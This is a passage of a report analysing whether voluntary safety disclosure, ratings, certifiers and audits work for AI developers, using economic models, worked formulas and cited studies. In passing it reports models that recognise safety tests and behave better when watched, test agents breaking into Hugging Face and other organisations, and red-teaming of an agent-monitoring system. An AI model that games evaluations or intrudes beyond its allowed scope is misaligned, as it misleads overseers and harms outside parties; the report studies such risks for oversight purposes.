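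This is quality that the seller may know but cannot prove, though Abraham and Bucknall think developers could prove more if they wanted to. Replicate, a company that hosts other firms' models, gives each version a digital fingerprint, so a researcher can later confirm that a model is the version he tested. Such a fingerprint would be most valuable to a developer that doesn't change its models. None of the nine offers an equivalent, which again suggests that customers aren't asking for one.

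Developers also limit what others can find out. Of the nine developers, Cohere bans benchmarking in its terms of service, and five others bar customers from using the service to build competing products, which could be read as a ban on benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Such terms make it harder for rivals to reveal information that a firm doesn't disclose.

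One person did all the scoring for this study, although a second checked the evidence, and the study covers only what an outsider can see. A firm's rank also depends heavily on the questions asked, so a customer looking for the most open firm would get a different answer from each ranking. Cohere came last in the study of frameworks but here earned the highest share of the points available to it. AI21 Labs was third of 13 in the transparency index but second-last here.

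Evaluators who work inside a firm could check which version it tested and which it sells. OpenAI has agreed to admit such evaluators in some form, thezvi reports in *AI #197*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026.

### How far to trust the tests

Even if a customer knows that he has the tested model, the test may be poor. Reports on dangerous abilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, are especially hard to check. Of the 13 firms in the transparency index, only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. A developer has a good reason not to publish that much about biological weapons tests, since a full set of questions and correct answers might itself help someone build a weapon. Proof of safety would then have to come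 from somebody who could examine the tests in private.

When developers do publish such results, the figures may not describe the product they sell. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 gives some dangerous-capability results as the highest score among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible precaution if the aim is to rule out a danger, but customers learn little from it about the model they can buy, which may be less dangerous. Short tests of safeguards, by contrast, may make a model look safer than it is. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

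The tests also cover too little. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks concentrate on a few known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that most firms scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown ones. A firm could publish every score it has and still leave customers uninformed about the dangers it didn't test for, as with the two-part product whose test measured only one part.

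A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to a report in The Decoder, summarised on AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Such a test wrongly passes a poor model that behaves well when it detects the test.

In the earlier example, poor sellers passed the test one time in three, and a pass was worth 0.75. Suppose a poor model recognises the test half the time and always passes when it does. If it still passes one time in three otherwise, it passes two times in three overall, and a pass is worth only 0.60. Repeating the test would add little, since a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

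Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability. Of the 138 often-failed problems it examined, at least 59 per cent had checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and such exposure helps poor models pass. SWE-bench Verified measures skill, not safety, but safety tests with either fault would mislead customers in the same way.

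### Bad news that developers published themselves

Developers published bad news about themselves in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk, on a scale that OpenAI had designed. In August it released a technical report on an incident in which its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly.

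If a firm lost nothing by staying silent, it's hard to see why it would publish any of this safety information. Unravelling is one explanation, but it requires customers to know that the firm had something to report and to think less of it for saying nothing.

In the Hugging Face case, discovery by others is a simpler explanation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, and someone else might have traced it to OpenAI. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's. The three organisations might have found the break-ins themselves, and news of one incident may have made it riskier to hide another. This would fit Jung and Kwon's account of outside news prompting disclosure, but the dates don't prove that this was Anthropic's motive.

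OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating without anyone outside the company having to discover anything first. California law may have contributed. Stelling and colleagues explain that the state requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A developer that has promised to rate its models takes a legal risk if it ignores its own tests.

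The rating can also help sales, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking is very capable, and some customers want that ability to find weaknesses in their own systems. The same fact may repel one audience and attract another, as with the firm that doesn't know whether its investors prefer steady or variable returns. An incident report has no such appeal, so publishing one is better evidence that a developer will disclose something that hurts its sales.

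A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may be withholding them. Firms that monitor their models closely will find more incidents than firms that don't. A customer who compared developers by counting their reports could therefore conclude that the most watchful were the least safe, and buy from one that had never checked.

### Whether silence costs a developer customers

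None of these studies measures whether users or buyers penalise a developer for staying silent. The indices record what firms disclosed, and the tracker records how models behaved, but neither includes sales, prices or how many customers switched. Raters penalise silence when they give a developer a low score for it, but buyers may never have seen that score.

The best indirect evidence is that disclosure varies with the kind of customer a firm serves. In the 2025 transparency index, firms that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for firms that sell to both businesses and consumers and about 23 for those that sell mainly to consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safeguards. IBM advertises its models on this basis. If business customers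 read disclosures and consumers mostly don't, firms that depend on businesses have more to gain by publishing.

But the groups are small, with four firms in the first and two in the last, and Amazon scored only 39 despite being in the first group. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also compete with much better-known developers, and they may be more open in order to attract attention, like the HMOs that sought accreditation to set themselves apart.

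*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asks more directly what buyers want. One survey question asks people to imagine choosing a model for a new chatbot and to rank several kinds of information, such as the model's limits, its training data and reports comparing its safety with that of other models. The answers can show which facts buyers would find useful, but not what buyers would think of a developer that left one out, because no developer in the imagined scenario withholds anything.

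Developers may care more about potential employees and regulators than about users. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms respond to public ratings particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. An engineer choosing between employers, or an official drafting a rule, may notice an omission in a safety report that users would miss.

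## Do voluntary ratings lose force as user numbers grow?

If users' reactions affect whether a developer chooses to get rated, the number of users may matter. An opt-in safety rating might work while developers are small but lose force once hundreds of millions of people use their products. Force here means the share of developers that choose to get rated, which is 1 − t in the uniform model.

No published paper appears to prove this claim or measure the effect, although several address parts of the question, such as whether firms with more customers make better products. Unless a source is named, the formulas and worked examples below are this report's own untested extensions of the uniform model.

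### A fixed cost spread over more users

When proof costs c per user, only sellers with quality above 2c disclose. Much of the cost of a safety rating is fixed, because a certifier can test a model once however many people use it. If the rating costs C and the developer has N users, c is C/N, so

t = 2C/N

Suppose the rating costs 100. If each developer has 1,000 users, the threshold is 0.2 and the worst fifth of developers stay silent. If each has 100,000 users, the threshold is 0.002 and almost every developer gets rated. User growth therefore strengthens unravelling. The HMOs that applied for accreditation were mostly the larger ones, which fits this pattern.

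Beyond some point, more users may no longer lead to more disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) explains that a cost stops unravelling only if it is large enough to offset what some firm would gain by disclosing. In the earlier example with five qualities, the seller of quality 2 gains 0.5 per user by disclosing in the third round. A cost of 0.1 per user doesn't deter it, so every seller except the worst already discloses, and a lower cost would not add to disclosure.

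N is the number of users each developer has, not the number in the whole market. If the market grows tenfold and so does the number of developers, each has as many users as before and the threshold stays the same. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar point about safety research, which is also largely a fixed cost. More competition leaves each firm with less output, so the research earns less. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.)

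Economists sometimes measure a market's size by its number of firms. Earlier models predicted full disclosure in markets with many firms when consumers can search at no cost. But *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (2025) finds that disclosure can remain partial if some consumers are casual, meaning that searching is costly for them. A firm with many rivals will rarely win over a selective consumer, so it concentrates on persuading the casual ones who happen to visit.

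### How many users react to a rating

The formula assumes that every user reads ratings and can switch developers. If only a share k does, the threshold is

t = 2C/(kN)

A rating's force depends on kN, the number of users (N) multiplied by the share who would react (k). Suppose that a developer has 1,000 users and half of them would react, so that t is 0.4. If it grows to 100,000 users and only 1 per cent would react, the number reacting doubles from 500 to 1,000 and t falls to 0.2. The rating loses force only if k shrinks by a larger factor than N grows, which here would mean k falling below 0.5 per cent.

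This assumes that a developer can charge a higher price to users who react to the rating. If everyone pays the same price, the share of users who read the rating can matter more than their number. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) shows that sellers may not disclose if too few customers can understand the disclosure.

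For example, suppose that no developer has a rating and every user will pay 0.5. A developer of quality 0.9 could publish a rating and charge 0.9, but only users who understood the rating would pay that much. If they made up 40 per cent of users, the developer would earn 0.36 per user instead of 0.5. It would also gain nothing by publishing the rating and keeping its price at 0.5. Having a thousand times as many users wouldn't change this, but raising the share who understand ratings to 60 per cent would, because the developer could then earn 0.54 per user. Disclosure is still possible at 40 per cent if the users who understand ratings already expect it, because a developer that didn't publish would lose them.

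### Growth and spending on quality

A rating benefits the public only if it leads developers to make safer products or users to choose them. Like the cost of a rating, the cost of safety research can be spread over many users, and there is better evidence on how market size affects this kind of spending.

Berry and Waldfogel (2003), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, compared newspapers and restaurants across American cities. Average newspaper quality was higher in larger cities, where a paper can spread the salaries of additional reporters over more readers. A better restaurant has to spend more on each meal, and larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, from poor to excellent. Safety training is more like reporting because its cost depends little on the number of users. Having people review conversations is more like cooking, since each additional review adds to the cost. Berry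 and Waldfogel didn't study disclosure, so their results support only the half of the argument about quality.

A larger firm also has more to lose from a bad product. In *Is Bigger Better?* (Fishman and Rob, 2005), firms pay a fixed cost for quality each period, and customers learn how good a product is by using it. Satisfied customers tell new ones, so a good firm gradually grows, but it loses these referrals after a single bad product. In at least some equilibria, larger firms invest more to protect their reputations. In another equilibrium, firms invest nothing, and consumers ignore reputation because they expect this.

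Fishman and Rob cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu that fits the first kind of equilibrium. After a seller's first negative review, its sales grew more slowly and it received further negative reviews about twice as often. But eBay buyers soon find out whether they got what they paid for, so the result may not apply to rare AI failures.

The nearest published result on AI is in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider and the agencies can each pay for more safety training data. Tsoy finds that their combined investment never falls as the number of consumers grows, and usually rises.

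While agencies are paying for their own data, the total amount of data in Tsoy's model is proportional to

M^(1/(1 + β))

where M is the number of consumers and β measures how quickly extra data reduces accidents. If β is 1, a market four times as large leads to twice as much data, which halves the rate of avoidable accidents. But people use the chatbots four times as much, so the number of these accidents doubles. A larger market can therefore be safer for each user and still cause more harm overall.

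The provider's investment rises only up to a point. Once agencies also collect data, the provider's data just saves them some of that expense, and this saving doesn't depend on how many consumers they have. The agencies in Tsoy's model also know what accidents cost them, so they don't need a rating. The model covers frequent, minor errors and leaves out catastrophes.

### Naive users, lawsuits and lock-in

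A product's later users may differ from its first ones. In particular, more of them may be naive readers. When naive users make up a share s of all users and a rating costs C, the threshold is

t = (2C/N + s)/(1 + s)

With C at 100, N at 1,000 and one user in ten naive, t is 0.27. If N grows to 100,000 and the naive share stays the same, t falls to 0.09. The rating would lose force overall only if the naive share rose above 37 per cent, which could happen but isn't an effect of growth itself. If later users ignored ratings instead of misreading silence, those users would affect the result only by reducing k.

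Some costs of disclosure grow with the number of users. The legal risk of publishing a safety report is one, since a developer with more users faces more potential claims. If this adds ℓ to the cost per user, then with sceptical users

t = 2(C/N + ℓ)

If C is 100 and ℓ is 0.05, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 users helps by reducing the threshold t from 0.30 to 0.10, but no amount of growth can reduce it below 0.10.

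Growth weakens the rating only if the cost per user rises. Trout discusses *judgment-proof* firms, which can't afford to pay for the harm they cause. A small start-up may have little to lose from a lawsuit, whereas a large developer could lose billions. If ℓ rises from zero to 0.15 as N grows from 1,000 to 100,000, t rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

*Lock-in* occurs when users find it hard to switch. Someone who has built his work around one AI system may stay with it whatever its rating. In the extreme case, only new users choose between developers. If a rating costs 100 a year, a developer that attracts its first 1,000 users this year has a threshold of 0.2. A developer with 100,000 users and annual growth of 1 per cent has the same threshold, because it also has only 1,000 new users to attract. If its growth slows to 0.4 per cent, its threshold rises to 0.5.

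With complete lock-in, the rating's force depends on how many people choose a developer each year. It is strongest while the market is growing fast and weakens once most people have chosen. New users may look at ratings more carefully if they expect to be stuck with their choice for years. But the developer may replace the model during that time, and the rating they relied on may no longer apply.

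### Harm that everyone shares

So far, each user has received the full benefit of choosing a safer system. But an unsafe system may damage something that everyone depends on, such as a payment network. Suppose N people all use AI and share any loss equally. The total expected loss is L(1 − q), where q is the average safety of the systems they use.

If one user switches to a safer system, average safety rises by 1/N of the difference in quality between the two. The total loss falls by L/N times this difference, but the user gets only 1/N of the benefit. He would therefore pay L/N² times the quality difference. All N users together would pay L/N times the difference. A developer at the threshold gains (L/N)(t/2) from a rating, and setting this equal to the cost C gives

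t = 2CN/L

Suppose C is 5 and L is 100,000. Then t is 0.1 with 1,000 users and 0.4 with 4,000. Growth now weakens the rating because each user's choice has less effect on the total loss and each user bears a smaller share of it. Beyond 10,000 users, no developer gets rated. If the same losses fell entirely on the users whose choices caused them, t would be 0.0001 however many users there were.

This is the best argument for the claim, but it depends on two special assumptions. The possible loss must stay fixed as people adopt AI, and the group that bears the loss must grow with the number of users. If each new user adds the same amount ℓ to the possible loss, then L = ℓN and the threshold no longer depends on N. The group may also include people who don't use AI, so let P be the number of people who would share the loss.

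| Who shares the loss | Possible loss | Threshold (t) | Effect of more users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The N users | Fixed at L | 2CN/L | The rating gets weaker |
| The N users | Grows as ℓN | 2C/ℓ | None |
| A fixed public of P people | Fixed at L | 2CP/L | None |
| A fixed public of P people | Grows as ℓN | 2CP/(ℓN) | The rating gets stronger |

The lower half of the table probably fits large-scale AI risks better, because a serious cyberattack or an epidemic would harm people whether or not they used AI. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which governments could use to suppress political speech. Microsoft called for regulation of the technology partly because a company may not find safeguards worth the cost.

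Private demand for protection from shared harm is very weak in these cases even before the market grows. Suppose an unsafe system would cause an expected loss of $80 billion, or $10 for each of 8 billion people. In the third row of the table, all the system's users together would pay only $10 to make it perfectly safe, because each user controls a small part of the risk and bears only $10 of the loss. That is too little for any developer to buy a rating, whether it has a thousand users or a billion.

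Trout reaches a similar conclusion about accidents in general. Liability matters more when an accident harms outsiders, as when a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, because markets do less to prevent such accidents.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that users are entirely selfish. Suppose that each user in the earlier example cares about losses to others 1 per cent as much as about their own. The threshold is then about 0.01 with either 1,000 or 4,000 users, instead of 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. Even slight concern for others lowers the threshold a lot because there are so many of them. However, people who say they care about AI safety may not be willing to pay for it.

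### What users learn from one another

More users will find more faults, and if they share these, others can judge a system without a rating. In *Market size, firm size and reputation for quality*, Fishman and Jelnov assume that people hear about firms from past customers, so people are more likely to know the quality of a firm with a larger market share.

Common faults can become public quickly. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from May 2024, after Google introduced AI answers to searches. One answer suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. A post about it spread widely, newspapers reported it, and Google adjusted the feature.

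To see how this affects a rating, suppose that one public failure is enough to reveal a system's quality to everyone. Let m be the number of users at which one such failure is expected. The chance that no failure has occurred is e^(−N/m), and a rating tells users something new only in that case. The threshold becomes

t = 2C/(N × e^(−N/m))

The next table assumes that C is 100 and that each user has 100 conversations with the system. The common fault appears once in a million conversations, which makes m 10,000. The rare fault appears once in a billion, which makes m 10 million.

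| Users (N) | Threshold with a common fault | Threshold with a rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 50,000 | 0.59 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | No developer gets rated | 0.002 |

With the common fault, growth in user numbers first strengthens the rating by spreading its cost. The rating has the most force when N equals m. Beyond that point it weakens because users will probably learn the quality without it, so the decline does them little harm. With the rare fault, the rating keeps gaining force as user numbers grow.

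The certifier may also miss a rare fault, though. Ordinary testing will almost certainly not catch one that appears only once in a billion conversations, so the certifier would have to look for it deliberately, for example by attacking the system. Otherwise the rating might have plenty of force without reflecting the danger that worries users most.

Public complaints can also mislead people who compare developers of different sizes. In *The Surprising Reason Small Companies Get Better Reviews*, Stone reports that Klostermann and colleagues found that larger companies get worse reviews than smaller ones for products of identical quality. Customers feel less empathy for a large company, so they are less inclined to praise it and more likely to criticise it. A large developer could therefore have a worse reputation than a small one whose system is no safer, which would give the large developer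 a reason to want an independent rating.

### Game models of users and AI developers

Several recent papers use evolutionary game theory to model how users respond to information about developers' safety. In these models, people and firms copy whichever strategies have been earning the most. Users and developers meet in pairs or small groups, and the models average the results, so the number of users has no effect on a developer's incentives.

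In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users deal with a developer repeatedly and can pay to check whether its system is safe. Some always trust it, some never use it, some check and leave if they find it unsafe, and some stop checking regularly after a run of good results.

Suppose a developer earns 4 per round from each user who adopts its system, and making the system safe costs 1 per user per round. With a safe system, it keeps 3 per user per round. With an unsafe one, it still earns 4 from each user who trusts it, but users who check leave after the first round, so over ten rounds it earns an average of only 0.4 per round from each of them. Without any penalty for unsafe systems, safety is more profitable if more than 28 per cent of users check, whether there are a thousand users or a billion.

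Spreading the cost of safety over more users would change this. If the developer had ten times as many users and the total cost stayed the same, safety would cost 0.1 per user, and only about 3 per cent of users would need to check. Growth could therefore let a few careful users protect everyone else.

Bashir and colleagues find three outcomes that can last: unsafe developers with no users, unsafe developers with many users, and safe developers with many users. The safe outcome requires penalties that exceed the extra cost of safety, and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. Users' vigilance alone isn't enough, because once every developer is safe, checking wastes money and users stop doing it. Developers can then save money by becoming unsafe.

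In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, users can pay for reports from journalists who investigate developers. Safe development breaks down if the reports are too unreliable or expensive. Each user in the model pays a fixed price for a report, but in reality many readers can share the cost of one investigation.

Suppose that 90 per cent of developers are safe and reports are right 90 per cent of the time. If a safe system is worth 1 to a user and an unsafe one is worth −2, the model's payoffs imply that he gains 0.09 by following the reports instead of trusting every developer. An investigation that costs 100 would therefore be too expensive for 1,000 readers, who would each have to pay 0.1, but affordable for 10,000, who would each pay 0.01. Larger audiences could pay for scrutiny even when unsafe developers are rare.

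Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let the commentators decide whether to investigate, and add regulators. Each game involves one user, one commentator, one developer and one regulator. When users follow their advice, commentators investigate if the cost is less than

p(b + w)

where p is the chance that they would be wrong without investigating, b is what they gain in reputation by being right and w is what they lose by being wrong. None of these depends on the size of the audience. If commentators with more readers had more reputation at stake, growth would encourage them to investigate.

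Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, leave users out altogether. Developers race for a large prize and may promise each other to take precautions, with penalties for breaking the promise. Without promises, they settle on taking precautions only if the chance of disaster is greater than

1 − 1/(3s)

where s is how many times faster an unsafe developer works. If s is 1.5, the chance has to exceed 78 per cent, although developers as a group would be better off with precautions at anything above 33 per cent. If more users only made the prize larger, neither figure would change. The race would be just as dangerous, and the model has no users who could respond to a rating.

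None of these models lets a developer decide whether to be rated, so they can't show whether growth would lead more developers to disclose.

### Twelve times as many users

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and about 1.2 billion in September 2026. If a rating cost $12 million in both years, it would cost 12 cents per weekly user in 2023 and 1 cent in 2026. The rating would have lost force through inattention or lock-in only if the share of users who react to it had fallen by more than eleven-twelfths, for instance from 30 per cent to below 2.5 per cent.

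Growth on this scale also changes which faults count as rare. If each user had ten conversations a week, a fault that appeared once in a billion conversations would appear about 12 times a week. Somebody would still have to notice it and trace it to the system. Users would learn about a catastrophic fault only after the damage was done.

These figures illustrate the formulas but don't test them. Nobody has measured how many ChatGPT users would switch because of a safety rating, and the product, its competitors and its users have all changed since 2023. A test would need to compare developers of different sizes that had the same opportunity to be rated, and measure how many of their users noticed the ratings.

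| As user numbers grow, the rating becomes | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Stronger | The rating has a fixed cost, and the number of users who react to it rises |
| Stronger | A fixed public shares the harm, and each new user adds to the risk |
| Unchanged | The cost of the rating rises in proportion to the number of users |
| Unchanged | The number of developers grows as fast as the number of users |
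| Unchanged | The cost is already too small to deter any developer except the worst |
| Unchanged | Users share the harm, and the possible loss grows in proportion to their number |
| Weaker | The share of users who react falls faster than the total rises |
| Weaker | Naive users become common enough to outweigh the lower cost per user |
| Weaker | Disclosure exposes larger developers to much higher legal costs per user |
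| Weaker | Users are locked in, and fewer new ones arrive each year |
| Weaker | Users share a possible loss that stays the same size |
| Weaker | Faults are common enough for users to discover them without a rating |

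## Certifiers, audits and mandatory disclosure

More users can help pay for a rating, but they don't help a developer that can't prove its system is safe. An outside certifier can turn what the developer knows into evidence, and a law can require the developer to run tests, publish results or submit to an audit. Each remedy satisfies only some of the assumptions behind the unravelling argument.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

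A certifier may profit by withholding information from buyers. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that chooses how much of its findings to reveal. In a class of markets, it profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains.

In this version of the uniform model, sellers know their quality but cannot prove it without the certifier. If the certifier publishes exact scores for a flat fee of 0.25, only sellers with quality above 0.5 apply, because the threshold is twice the fee. The certifier then earns an average of 0.125 per seller in the market, the most it can earn from exact scores at a flat fee.

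Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller that pays, whatever the quality. If buyers expect all sellers to have a certificate, they value a certified product at 0.5 and assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst quality. Every seller will therefore pay up to 0.5. Buyers' scepticism normally makes sellers reveal their quality, but here it only makes them pay the certifier, which earns four times as much as before while buyers learn nothing.

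The certifier has to reveal a little more if some products are harmful. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from −0.25 to 1, so buyers would be better off without the worst fifth of products. The certifier earns the most by refusing those and selling the rest identical certificates for 0.5 each. Buyers can then tell that a certified product does more good than harm, but they can't use the certificates to compare two certified products.

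A rival certifier could break this arrangement. If it sold exact scores for 0.1, a seller of quality 0.9 would keep 0.8 instead of nothing. Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation.

Sales of the empty certificate in this example also depend on what buyers expect. If buyers thought that no seller would buy it, they would value a product without one at 0.5, and no seller would pay for the certificate. A certifier's desire for profit doesn't always keep buyers ignorant. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) finds that a certifier can guarantee itself more revenue by splitting its evidence into pieces and selling them separately, and that the best menu of pieces leads to full revelation.

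In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) find that a certifier gives the seller more reason to make good products, but that quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

### Who pays the certifier

The certificate is empty partly because the fee is flat. If the certifier could charge each seller a fee equal to its score, such as 0.9 for a score of 0.9, it could publish exact scores and still earn 0.5 on average. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier can make the same maximum profit with either kind of fee, but that it reveals less with a flat fee.

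Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, credit rating agencies commonly charged more for better ratings. Regulators blamed these fees for inflated ratings and proposed flat fees, paid in advance. Pollrich and Strausz assume that certifiers report honestly, so their model captures the loss of transparency under a flat fee but not any gain in honesty.

The buyer, rather than the seller, could pay for certification. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that buyers then learn nothing about a product's quality from a missing certificate, because they themselves chose not to have the product tested. When sellers pay, a missing certificate suggests that the seller had something to hide.

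A certifier paid by buyers profits from their uncertainty about quality. Suppose a product sells for $8 and is worth $10 if it is good and $2 if it is bad. A test can save a buyer from losing $6 on a bad product, so it is worth $0.60 if one in ten products at that price is bad, and $1.50 if one in four is. In Stahl and Strausz's model, such a certifier sets its fee to keep the market as opaque as possible. They conclude that sellers should pay for certification wherever transparency benefits society, although they leave out the risk that sellers corrupt the certifier.

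### How demanding the test should be

Sellers who choose their own test tend to choose an easy one. DeMarzo and colleagues study sellers who don't know their quality before testing, choose a test in private and may get no result from it. They find that sellers choose the test that makes silence worth the least. If buyers expected test A, but silence would be worth less under test B, a seller could secretly switch to B and publish a good result. After a bad result, it could stay silent and still get the higher price that buyers pay when they assume a silent seller used A.

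In the uniform model, if nine sellers in ten get a result, buyers pay a silent seller 0.24 under an exact test. They pay the same under a pass/fail test with a pass mark of 0.24, because sellers hide the same results. Sellers will therefore choose the pass/fail test if it is even slightly cheaper. Prices then reflect only 37 per cent of the variance in quality, compared with 77 per cent under the exact test. A regulator could increase this to 62 per cent by raising the pass mark to 0.54. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a monopoly certifier also sets a higher pass mark than sellers would, but that fewer sellers take its test because it charges more.

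A less precise test can sometimes give the market more information. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) studies owners who learn their product's quality only by paying a monopoly certifier, and who may keep the product if the price is too low. Suppose that products are worth 20 per cent less to their owners than to buyers, with expected values of 0.4 and 0.5 before testing. If buyers expect every owner to buy an exact test, they will pay nothing for an untested product, so an owner without a test keeps it. Testing would raise his expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.5, so he will pay up to 0.1 for it.

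The certifier does better by charging 0.18, a price at which five in nine owners buy the test. An owner who shows no result then gets 0.4, by the formula for sellers who may have no proof. An owner who tests can hide a bad result and still get 0.4, so he expects 0.58, and the test is worth 0.18 to him. The certifier's income is the same as before, but it runs fewer tests, so it makes more profit if each test costs it anything. Two-thirds of owners show nothing. Unlike in Dye's model, where some sellers happen to lack evidence, some owners here lack it because of the certifier's price.

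Suppose a regulator makes the certifier give a single grade to every quality below 0.8 and exact scores only above that. The low grade is worth 0.4, the fee drops to 0.1, and every owner gets tested. Prices then reflect 49 per cent of the variation in quality, up from 36 per cent with the exact test.

Asseyer and Weksler compare two American examples. Credit rating agencies use about 20 grades, and only about half of municipal bonds have a rating. Energy Star, a label for energy efficiency with at most three grades, covers 96 per cent of the dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports the theory only weakly.

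A certifier that only wants to inform the public may still prefer rough grades to exact scores, because more middling sellers will apply. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows this for sellers that know their quality. If applying costs 0.4 in the uniform model, only sellers with quality above 0.8 apply for exact scores, and prices reflect 49 per cent of the variation in quality. With a pass mark of 0.5, half of all sellers apply and prices reflect 75 per cent of the variation.

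Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading information for 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries. Only five of these used exact or fine grades, compared with all five of the compulsory labels. A voluntary safety label for AI might therefore need to use coarse grades to attract mediocre developers, while a compulsory one could publish exact results.

### Duties to test, to publish and to be audited

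A law can force sellers to do what they wouldn't do voluntarily, but it has to match the reason that buyers lack information.

| Duty | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To test | The seller does not know its quality | The seller hides a bad result or uses an easy test |
| To publish | The seller has evidence but withholds it | The seller avoids testing or publishes something unreadable |
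| To be audited | The seller knows its quality but cannot prove it | The auditor sees too little or reports only to the seller |

A duty to publish helps most when sellers already have good evidence and buyers don't distrust silence enough, as may have happened with salad dressing. It does little about opacity and can make it worse unless the law also requires sellers to test. An audit is useful when buyers would otherwise have to take the seller's word, for instance about how a developer guards its models against theft.

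None of these duties helps if nobody has a valid way to measure quality. Suppose that every seller publishes a score x between 0 and 1. With probability r the score equals the product's true quality, and otherwise it is a random number. A buyer should then value the product at

rx + (1 − r)/2

If r is 1, a score of 0.9 is worth 0.9. If r is 0.2, the same score is worth only 0.58, and a score of 0.1 is worth 0.42. If r is 0, the buyer should pay 0.5 whatever the score is, so requiring sellers to publish their scores gives buyers nothing to act on. An auditor can confirm that a seller ran the test correctly, but a correctly run test can still measure the wrong thing.

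The requirement could even do harm if buyers overestimate how meaningful the score is. Developers would then gain by training their models on the test questions. Better tests have to come before compulsory scores, or at least at the same time.

### Proposals for AI developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't earn well-founded trust by publishing more, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that independent auditors get access to a developer's private records, systems and staff, and then publish their conclusions.

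Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information and assess the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out any important deception by the developer. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so even a favourable audit depends partly on the developer's honesty.

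An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes its model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A developer could then use continuous monitoring to prove that it still sells the model the auditors examined.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, usually in the developer's own offices. A developer could then prove things that no test of the finished model can show, for example that it properly monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Cihon and colleagues call attributes of this kind Potemkin attributes.

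Early trials were small. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to use often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

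*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate based on what happens when people use a system, including whether it benefits them. The certifier would need to gather evidence from real use over time and check the company's governance. Such a certificate could show that a medical chatbot helps its patients, which a laboratory score can't. It is much less suited to rare disasters, because a system can have an excellent record until its first disaster.

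Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Nearly three-quarters thought companies with better responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27 per cent felt they had the in-house expertise to judge those practices. Investors who lack that expertise might respond to a certificate but not to a long safety report.

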